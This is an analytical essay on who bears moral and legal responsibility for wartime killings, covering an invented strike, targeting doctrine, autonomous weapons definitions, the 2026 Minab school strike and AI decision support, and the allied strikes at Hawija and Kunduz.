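# Who Is Responsible for Killing in War When the Decision Is Shared, and When a Machine Selects the Target

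## What does it mean to be responsible for a killing in war?

Moral philosophers, international lawyers and soldiers have long argued over who is responsible when an armed force kills someone. Responsibility is harder to assign than in a murder because killing in war is often lawful, and because a modern military splits the decision to kill among many people, most of whom never see the person who dies. Weapons that choose their own targets make it harder still. Governments have been writing policy on these weapons since at least 2012, when the US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons.

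In an invented case, a defence minister authorises attacks on the leaders of a militia. An intelligence analyst, relying on drone footage that is six days old, reports that some of them run a command post on the ground floor of a house at the edge of a town. A commander orders an attack on the house for that night. The strike needs a military lawyer's approval, and the lawyer gives it after reading a file that lists the expected number of civilian deaths as zero. A pilot drops the bomb, which kills four militia leaders and seven members of a family who had moved into the upper floor two days earlier.

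### Five senses of responsibility

All five officials are responsible for the family's deaths in one sense of the word, but possibly none of them is in another. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: being a cause of an outcome, having a role that carries tasks or duties, being liable to a legal penalty, and being morally responsible. For killing in war, it helps to split the legal sense in two, making five in all, because a person is punished but a state pays compensation.

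Causing the death is the least demanding of them. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. One set sufficient to kill the family contains the minister's authorisation, the analyst's report, the commander's order, the lawyer's clearance, the pilot's release of the bomb and the family's presence upstairs. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not have killed them, so each is a cause. If a second analyst had independently sent in the same report, neither report would have been needed for the strike to go ahead. A simpler test, which asks whether the family would have died anyway, would then count neither analyst as a cause. The test that Porter and colleagues use counts both, because each report is necessary to a set that leaves the other one out. But their test is very broad. The family's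 decision to move house also passes it, and the clear weather might too, so the test can help an investigator decide where to look but can't establish who is to blame.

Role responsibility is what a person in a given post is supposed to do, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues think it is reasonable to assign a duty only if it is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available and does not conflict with the person's other duties. In the invented strike, it was unclear who had to look at the house again before the attack. The analyst assumed that the commander's staff would do it, while the staff assumed that any report in the system was current. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that roles can fail because a responsibility is unassigned, duplicated or never communicated. If nobody was assigned to look again,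 nobody failed in that duty, although somebody may have failed in the duty to assign it.

Moral blame requires more than a causal contribution. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022), a chapter on civilian harm and military AI, uses a two-part test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The person's action must have caused the harm or contributed significantly to it, and the action must have been faulty. The fault may be deliberate, reckless (the person foresaw the harm and did nothing to prevent it), or negligent (the person never considered harm that was probable). Devitt adds that the person must have understood the situation, been able to intervene, and been free to decide. Bad information excuses a person unless they kept themselves from being better informed.

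By these standards the pilot looks blameless. The analyst was reckless if they saw the danger in the old date and sent the report without comment, and negligent if they never thought about the date. The lawyer's case is harder to judge because the file was misleading, but the lawyer could have asked where the zero came from and didn't.

Scholars disagree about whether the army itself can deserve blame, as well as the people in it. Devitt treats military organisations as morally responsible alongside individuals, but grants the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Porter and colleagues also accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but only in a weak sense that ultimately reduces to the moral agency of their members.

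Criminal liability is narrower than blame. A prosecutor needs an offence that exists in law and must prove its mens rea, the state of mind the crime requires, such as intent or knowledge. Carelessness like the analyst's may deserve serious blame without being enough for a conviction.

What the state owes the family is a separate matter. Legal liability can mean paying compensation, and *What's my role?* notes that a party can be vicariously responsible for a harm without having causally contributed to it. A claim against a state is similar in that it does not depend on finding the guilty official, though it generally does depend on the strike having been unlawful. Governments that pay bereaved families often present the money as a gesture, without conceding that they owe it.

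### Accountability

Accountability here means the duty to explain oneself to someone who can impose consequences. Porter and colleagues use the word differently, for liability to moral sanction. Accountability is distinct from all five senses of responsibility, and either can exist without the other. The commander may have to justify the strike to a board of inquiry and do so well enough to be cleared of any blame. The analyst may deserve blame but never be questioned because the file stays secret. Accountability matters even where no one will be punished, because people who expect to have to explain themselves tend to take more care. Devitt opens with a remark to this effect by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who was writing in 1996 about computer systems.

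Official documents often use these words loosely. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, President Trump attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". However, the memorandum's "Accountability" clause covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not killing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This phrase most naturally means role responsibility, since a person can exercise a role but not blame. A commander could hold that role in full without being blamed, prosecuted or made to explain the decision.

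### Why a civilian death is not in itself a crime

Three duties in the law of war govern the hypothetical strike. Distinction, which soldiers also call discrimination, is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to verify a target and reduce harm to civilians, such as watching a house for another hour or choosing a smaller bomb.

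Proportionality concerns expected harm, so lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers could foresee when they decided, not by how many people died. A commander who attacked one parked lorry expecting forty civilian deaths broke the rule even if the street turned out to be empty, while one who reasonably expected no civilian deaths but killed seven civilians may not have broken it. The law sets no specific number at which harm becomes excessive.

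The officials in the invented strike aimed at a militia command post, so they respected distinction. Based on the figure in the file, they also respected proportionality. It is less clear that they took adequate precautions. If a drone was free that evening to take a second look, failing to send it may have been a breach of the law. A breach is not automatically a crime, because the officials may have lacked the required mental state (mens rea). The state has therefore quite possibly broken the law in a strike that killed seven people, but a court might still have nobody to convict.

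As Devitt puts it, harm to civilians can be legal when it is unintentional and incidental to a military objective. States drew up the laws of war to restrain war while continuing to fight it, and if every civilian death were a crime, no army could lawfully fight in a town.

Political scientist Neta Crawford thinks this latitude hides a good deal. In Devitt's account, Crawford divides collateral damage into genuine accidents, deaths that attackers foresee and accept as proportionate, and systemic deaths that result from rules of engagement, standard procedures and the law itself. Rules of engagement are a government's or commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. Crawford objects that militaries classify systemic deaths as accidents or blame them on a few bad individuals. The invented strike fits this criticism well. The family's arrival was bad luck, but the same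 thing will happen again to a force whose procedures allow it to bomb on six-day-old footage, and the people who wrote those procedures were nowhere near the strike.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Humans made all the judgments in the invented strike, but two kinds of machine can take over some of them. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human to approve. It might scan the footage and flag the house in place of the analyst. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With an autonomous weapon, the commander would send a drone over the district with a description of the militia's vehicles and leave the drone to find one, rather than pick a house.

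There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. Many discussions use the American one, from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but no revised text seems to have appeared in the news by early December. The 2023 text classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

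A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group has to be something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not any tank of a given model. The weapon may also find and track potential targets, prioritize them, time the shot, and steer itself to the target. A "fire and forget" missile is one example. An autonomous weapon selects targets as well as engaging them. The department treats the operator-supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon, designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

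According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", an operator-supervised weapon has a human "on the loop", and a fully autonomous weapon leaves the human "out of the loop". Roughly, a weapon with a human in the loop attacks nothing until someone has chosen the target, and one with a human on the loop attacks unless someone stops it. Not everyone uses the phrases this way. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, puts semi-autonomous weapons under "on the loop". It also discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone, and concludes that an off switch does not put the commander on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and a human can barely keep up with it. Whether the commander is on the loop matters less in the American scheme than it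 might seem, because that scheme classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous anyway.

The classes are also less firm than they look, because one weapon can move between them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which means a human is in the loop. The article also gives a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation sighted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human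 has still selected them, or whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful attack.

The department requires every such weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that judgment can all come before the launch. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously, without a human in the loop.

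The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it mostly excludes decision-support systems. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this boundary is wrong. Bondar and Mande expect that software that gathers sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones will soon select and engage targets without an operator. They would call that software an autonomous weapon whether or not it is installed in an aircraft. The argument is persuasive for software that acts without approval. When a person still approves each target, the software remains decision support, and what matters is how meaningful that approval is.

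Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have a task. In their view, it cannot have moral duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and it cannot have legal duties or liability, because no legal system counts it as a person. If they are right, a machine that replaced the analyst or the pilot in the invented strike would take over some of what that person did, but the blame and the liability would either stay with the remaining people or fall on no one.

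One question is how morality and law divide responsibility among the people who contribute to a killing. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to blame any one of them for it, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. A second question is whether the division of responsibility changes when a machine selects the target, and in particular whether using the machine leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although no one can fairly be blamed for it.

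## Who decides what before a weapon is fired?

The five officials in the invented strike represent hundreds of real ones. In the armed forces of the United States and its close allies, a decision to attack passes through roughly four stages. Political leaders decide whom the country is fighting, defence officials and commanders write rules of engagement, a headquarters selects and checks targets, and a crew makes a last check and fires. People at every stage rely on earlier work that they did not do and usually cannot repeat.

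### Naming the enemy

A president or cabinet decides whether to use force and against whom, drawing on intelligence assessments, legal advice and its own political aims. Whether an armed conflict then exists in law depends on the facts, whatever the government declares. Fighting between the forces of two states is enough, but fighting between a state and an armed group must reach a certain intensity, and the group must have some organisation. Soldiers don't assess this for themselves, though it affects when they may kill. An official outside an armed conflict may kill only as a last resort, to stop an imminent threat to life, while a soldier in an armed conflict may kill an enemy soldier who is asleep.

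People further down the chain of command can't correct a mistake made at this stage. In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. US forces had by then destroyed several boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Many international lawyers rejected the claim of armed conflict. If they are right, the killings were unlawful no matter how carefully US crews identified each boat.

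The government also decides who belongs to the enemy. Once US authorities have declared a force hostile, American troops may attack its members on sight because of their status, whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. Troops may attack anyone else only because of conduct, meaning a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (signs that an attack is imminent). Similarly, under the law of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

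Targeting people for their status requires different evidence from targeting them for their conduct. An analyst can establish someone's status from a membership list or an intercepted call, weeks before the attack and from another continent. But somebody has to see conduct as it happens, and may have to judge whether a man digging beside a road is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. A similar distinction applies to buildings. A barracks is a military objective because of what it is, while a house generally becomes one only when fighters use it or plan to. An attack on a barracks can therefore rest entirely on records, and errors in those records can make the attack go wrong even if nobody misjudges anything that day.

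### Rules of engagement

In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, issue standing rules of engagement that the defence secretary approves. Commanders then ask for additions for a particular campaign. Lower headquarters may tighten the rules but can't loosen them on their own authority. The people who write the rules consider the law and the campaign's aims and diplomacy, but usually know nothing about the individual targets.

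Rules of engagement often forbid attacks that the law would allow. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses because civilian deaths were turning Afghans against his forces. The rules also set which officers can order which attacks. They might let a captain attack any vehicle that fires on the captain's troops, but leave the decision to strike a power station to a general. The captain assumes that the people in the vehicle belong to a force the government was entitled to fight.

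### The targeting cycle

US doctrine, which the military revised in 2026, has divided targeting into six phases. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists them as the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the results.

Most of the checking happens during target development. Analysts or an ally nominate a target, and analysts assemble a file on where it is, what it is for and why attacking it would help. Other analysts vet the intelligence. The commander's staff then validate the target by confirming that it is a lawful military objective, that the rules of engagement permit the attack and that the attack is still worth making. Just Security notes that the doctrine requires current data and a review of all sources of intelligence, so officers are not supposed to accept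 a database label without checking it. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command, but they mostly work from the file.

Officers do accept such labels, however. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to a New York Times (2026) report on the Minab strike.

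Planners also estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. Under the American method, they first look for civilian buildings within reach of the blast. If there are any, they consider a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of approach. They estimate casualties only if civilians would still be in danger, using tables of how many people usually occupy a building of that kind by day or by night. The method measures harm around a target that someone has already identified as military, so it gives little protection if that target is actually a school.

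The estimate helps determine who holds engagement authority, the power to approve the attack. A fairly junior commander may approve a strike expected to harm no civilians, while one that may kill many goes to a general or a minister. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than thirty civilians. The journalist Michael Gordon reported that July that they had proposed more than fifty such strikes and that all had been approved. Staff may have sent up only their strongest cases, but the need for senior approval doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle. An estimate that is too low can also keep the decision from reaching senior people at all. Under such a system, the estimate of zero in the invented strike would have made it less likely that anyone more senior than the commander looked at the file.

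### The final check

The crew carrying out an attack must make a positive identification, which in American usage means reasonable certainty that the object in front of them is the lawful target they were sent to attack. They also look for civilians who have arrived since the attack was planned. If the target turns out to be civilian, or the likely harm to civilians has become excessive, the law requires whoever finds out to call off the attack if they can. Crew members also have a duty to refuse an order that is plainly criminal.

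This check is limited by what the crew can see and whom they can ask. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship over Kunduz, in Afghanistan, found that the coordinates for their target led to an empty field. They searched for a building that fitted the description and settled on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital. Before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. General John Campbell, then the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, said that November that the staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital but failed to notice the match. The strike killed at least 42 people, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026).

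A planned attack can take weeks or months to prepare, which leaves time for every check. In a time-sensitive attack, such as one on a moving car, a small team goes through the same steps in minutes or hours while watching the target. In August 2021, American drone operators followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, believing that it carried a bomb. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The operators had misread current information. In a planned attack on a building, the usual danger is that the planners correctly read information that is out of date.

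### Control spread across many people

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has studied how armed forces choose targets, and concluded that people debating autonomous weapons often misunderstand how conventional ones are used. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof argued that they focus too much on the operator and the weapon at the moment of attack. Control is already spread across the targeting process, and the operator may have only a small part of it. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud never sees the target building and can't judge whether it is a command post. Other people made that judgment, and still others chose the bomb and estimated the harm it would do. Many strikes with conventional weapons would therefore fail a requirement that one person fully control each attack.

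Ekelhof's finding describes where control lies but doesn't establish whether there is enough of it. Spreading a decision across many people can make it safer, provided they don't all depend on the same information. Suppose five reviewers each catch four errors out of five. If they work from separate evidence, only about one error in 3,000 will get past all of them. If they all rely on the same wrong database entry, the last four may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

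### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary military inquiry found within two weeks that the United States was responsible. Almost everything known about how the strike happened comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an investigation that the Pentagon has not published.

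The chain of decisions began when President Trump decided to attack Iran and to make its navy a priority. The Revolutionary Guards' naval force had buildings on the same block as the school, and as military buildings these were lawful targets. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, the military agency that helps develop targets, had not made Iran's navy a priority. According to The New York Times, it had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea. The president's decision therefore led planners to use records that had probably received less attention than others. The rules of engagement for the opening strikes are not public, so it is hard to tell whether they played any part.

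The school building had once belonged to the naval base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images also show that the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted pink and blue. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

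Several people should have caught this. Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the intelligence agencies send them, and intelligence officers are expected to compare old data with recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. One analyst did remark in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, according to press reports cited in a July letter from 25 Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The analyst had entered the remark in a software tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times over the following years without correcting its entry in the database. In a separate letter, Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such doubts and what happens to a target after they do.

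CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that the databases also carried more general warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes anyway. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If this is accurate, a commander who overrode the warnings was arguably reckless, as the analyst in the invented strike may have been, even if nobody in the chain of command knew that the building was a school.

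Although information sometimes goes unverified in the first days of a war, as The New York Times observed, haste is a weak excuse for a planned attack on a building that could not move. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The playground had been visible in satellite images for years.

Later checks could do little once the label was wrong. Just Security argues that a lawyer who reviewed the target using the old classification would not have discovered the error. Planners who believed the building was an empty military facility could honestly have expected very few civilian casualties. The sailors who launched the missiles could not see the building, because a Tomahawk can fly hundreds of miles to coordinates that planners supply.

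It is less clear whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles. Just Security describes three hits. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and began calling parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two missiles, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the number was still unknown. If the crew had programmed all the missiles in advance, perhaps nobody looked at the effect of the first and reconsidered the rest.

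### The role of AI software

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from Palantir, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. This does not show that Maven proposed the school as a target.

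In March officials blamed the mistake on human error and told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But by September, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg had reported that the unpublished investigation identified heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of several failures, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification and too little time.

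These accounts can both be true. The building had probably been mislabelled since before Maven existed, so the software did not create the error, but it may have made the error harder to catch. According to Semafor, Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. A headquarters that can prepare strikes this quickly can easily approve more of them than its staff can check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Just Security raises another possibility, that the software took in the old label without checking it and made it look better supported by analysis than it was. No published evidence shows whether this happened at Minab.

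Crootof's title blames the Pentagon, and the older cases support that view up to a point. American forces hit the embassy in Belgrade and the hospital in Kunduz through poor checking, well before Maven. But the software may still have made a difference in 2026, when the number of targets was so large.

### The death toll and the investigation

Counts of the dead differ. In the first weeks, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, and many Western reports repeated the figure. Iranian state media later gave 168 children and 14 adults. Crust News reports the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, although most reports call the site a girls' school. The research group Airwars gives the best-documented figure in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a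 US strike*. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Its count and the prosecutor's are close enough to suggest that the early figures were too high. The Associated Press blames the lasting uncertainty on the Pentagon's silence and on the Iranian government's political use of the attack.

The last phase of the targeting cycle, the assessment of results, is supposed to reveal mistakes like this one. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. An official replied that a separate investigation, under a general from outside Central Command,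 was meant to replace that review. Lewis thinks the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

The general submitted a first version of the findings to Central Command in April. In May its chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. An official later said it was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further study. Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

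In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold back the Pentagon's own findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

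## Who answers when allies each make part of the decision?

As far as anyone has reported, Americans did all the work behind the Minab strike, from the database entry to the launch. In a coalition, one state may nominate the target, another may supply the intelligence or the airfield, and a third may drop the bomb.

US Central Command has described how allies divided the work of one strike on Islamic State snipers in Iraq. An Iraqi air controller prepared the request and planned the strike with coalition advisers. A coalition cell in Erbil then checked the intelligence and what it knew about civilians in the area, and its weapons experts chose the bomb and fuse. A coalition officer had the authority to approve the attack. In strikes planned further ahead, the work could be divided more crudely. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025),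 the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) selected and developed targets, then passed them to other countries to attack. Those countries did not get full access to the intelligence before or after the strike.

### Caveats and red cards

Governments use national caveats and red cards to limit what allies can ask their forces to do. A national caveat is a standing restriction, often on where troops may go or what they may do. For example, the Dutch F-16s that joined the campaign against Islamic State in October 2014 could at first bomb in Iraq but not in Syria. A red card is a refusal of a single mission, issued on a country's behalf by one of its officers at the coalition's headquarters, who checks each proposed strike against that country's rules of engagement.

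A country that refuses a strike keeps its own aircraft out of it, but this may not protect the people at the target, because the coalition can give the mission to another country. The refusing country also tends to keep helping in other ways. Canada withdrew its fighter jets from the same campaign in February 2016, but kept a tanker and surveillance planes there. The tanker refuelled other countries' aircraft, and the surveillance planes gathered intelligence for the coalition.

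### The law of state responsibility

Whether a state answers for help of this kind depends mainly on articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Their basic rule is that a state answers for its own organs, including its soldiers and intelligence analysts. If a Dutch pilot bombs a target that an American analyst chose, the bombing counts as Dutch conduct and the choice of target as American conduct.

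Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help, but not for the whole act, if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act, but lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this. When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 allows an injured state to hold each of them responsible, though it can't recover more than it lost.

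A bereaved family can't bring a claim under these articles itself. It needs its own government to bring one, or a national court willing to hear the case. The International Court of Justice also won't decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. A claim against a state that assisted a bombing can therefore fail because the state that dropped the bomb has not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

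Responsibility is also harder to assign when each ally has different information. Suppose three allies shared the invented strike on the militia's house. One nominates the house from six-day-old footage, another lends a runway, and the third bombs the house after hearing that the footage is current. If the bombing state's mistake was reasonable, it may have broken no rule. The state that lent the runway knows only that aircraft are taking off. The nominating state knows how old the footage is, but Article 16 requires a wrongful act by another state, and there may not have been one. The nominating state may still have directly breached the duty to take precautions, which binds those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. But proving this would require the nominating state's files.

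Ignorance does not always excuse a state, either. In a 2016 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, the lawyer Harriet Moynihan argued that a state has the knowledge Article 16 requires if it deliberately avoids learning of illegality despite credible evidence of it. That would cover a government that prefers not to ask, but it is less clear how it applies to one that asks and gets no answer.

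### Hawija, 2015

Late on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s took off to bomb an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The coalition had been working on the target for six months. The bombs set off far more explosive than the planners had expected, and the blast wrecked buildings well outside the target area. A Dutch commission of inquiry led by former minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 that at least 70 civilians had died. The peace organisation PAX puts the figure at 85 or more in *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*.

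The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), a letter to parliament giving the government's reply to the commission, quotes the main findings. The intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives. The Dutch detachment relied entirely on American intelligence, which its staff at the air headquarters in Qatar could hardly assess. They could check only in the last stages whether the coalition had followed its procedures. Just Security notes that no Dutch military lawyer was present to advise the red card holder. The Dutch asked the Americans to move the attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. The commission considered this careful, but the later hour can't have protected people at home in the houses nearby.

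However, the Dutch knew that the factory held explosives and that a secondary explosion was possible. Ministry documents showed that military chiefs went ahead after hearing that the damage might exceed the official estimate, DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. The commission also found that the Netherlands had knowingly taken a risk by joining the campaign with the wrong staff at the headquarters. Devitt argues that bad information excuses individuals only if they did not keep themselves from being better informed. It seems fair to apply the same condition to governments. By that standard the Netherlands has a partial excuse at best, because although it could never have matched American intelligence, it could have sent a lawyer and an intelligence officer, as it later did.

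The government maintains that the strike was lawful. "The Netherlands is responsible but not liable," the defence minister said in 2020 (DutchNews.nl, 2020). The commission left the question of lawfulness to the courts, where survivors had already sued. On 17 January 2024, a court in The Hague required the state to support its claim that the military could not have known the bombing would hit civilians, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. The state had argued that it could not produce the targeting file because most of it was classified and held by the United States, according to PAX. Dutch officers knew so little because they depended on American information, and that dependence also makes it harder for judges to decide whether the officers should have known more.

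The public did not learn that Dutch aircraft had bombed Hawija until investigative journalists revealed it four years later. The detachment commander's report after the attack had recorded no suspicion of civilian casualties. A later inquiry cleared him of any fault, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). He had telephoned the ministry within hours to warn of possible civilian deaths, and he had filled in the form as everyone did, reporting only what he or an ally could establish as fact. Of more than 500 such forms from that period, just one mentioned suspected civilian casualties. The inquiry may well have been fair to him, but the reporting system was almost useless for finding out whom the Dutch had killed.

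The Netherlands has spent about €4.4 million on projects for the town, and its defence minister apologised there in person in January 2026. That June, his successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, still refused to pay individual victims, arguing that payments would set a precedent and that it would be hard to keep them from being arbitrary, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026).

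Yet in March 2026 the same ministry had offered compensation for seven civilians killed by a Dutch air strike on a university building in Mosul ten years earlier. The difference seems to be that the factory in Hawija was a real military target, while the Islamic State members who had used the Mosul building had apparently left. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* explains that the American intelligence was seven weeks old, within the coalition's limit. CENTCOM had received an allegation about the strike in 2017 and dismissed it as "non-credible" without telling the Dutch. It has kept to that assessment since the Dutch published their evidence, so the two allies disagree about whether the strike killed any civilians.

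Dutch strikes used to go ahead unless a red card holder objected. Under the newer arrangement, a National Approval Authority, advised by at least a lawyer and an intelligence specialist, must approve each one. That makes it harder for a target to pass by default, but the government accepts that it will still need underlying intelligence from allies.

### Kunduz, 2009

At Hawija, the state that dropped the bombs knew less than the state that supplied the target. At Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, a German colonel gave the order and American pilots carried it out, and each side lacked something the other had.

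On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the German base. The insurgents brought in villagers to siphon off the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes what followed. The base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, had video from a surveillance aircraft, and an informant said that there were no civilians at the tankers. When the aircraft ran low on fuel, the NATO-led force's headquarters told Klein's staff that it could send others only if troops were in contact with the enemy. None were, but Klein declared "troops in contact" at about one in the morning, and two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. Klein refused, and at 1.49 the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs on his order.

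Nobody has established how many people died. The estimates in Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, a casebook entry that reprints much of the judgment, range from 14 to 142. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians, while an Afghan government inquiry counted 30 civilians among 99 dead. Germany paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people, without accepting that it had to.

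The pilots could see a crowd but could not tell Taliban fighters from villagers by their clothes. The declaration that brought them there was false, and Klein knew it. He knew about the crowd from the video and from one informant, whose answers reached him through an interpreter and a captain.

German federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Klein in March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. He could be guilty of the war crime only if he had been certain that the strike would cause disproportionate civilian deaths, and the prosecutors believed him when he said he had expected none. They treated any breach of the coalition's rules of engagement as irrelevant because those rules protected civilians more than the law did. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2011 that Klein had broken some of the rules and should not have ordered the strike, but it called his decision understandable.

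Abdul Hanan, an Afghan whose sons, aged twelve and eight, died in the strike on the tankers, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. Britain, France and three other governments intervened to argue that the United Nations Security Council had ultimate authority over the force, which would have put the case outside the court's jurisdiction. In February 2021 the judges held that Germany had a duty to investigate, partly because it had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops and the Afghan authorities could not legally prosecute them. The judges also found that Germany's investigation had been adequate.

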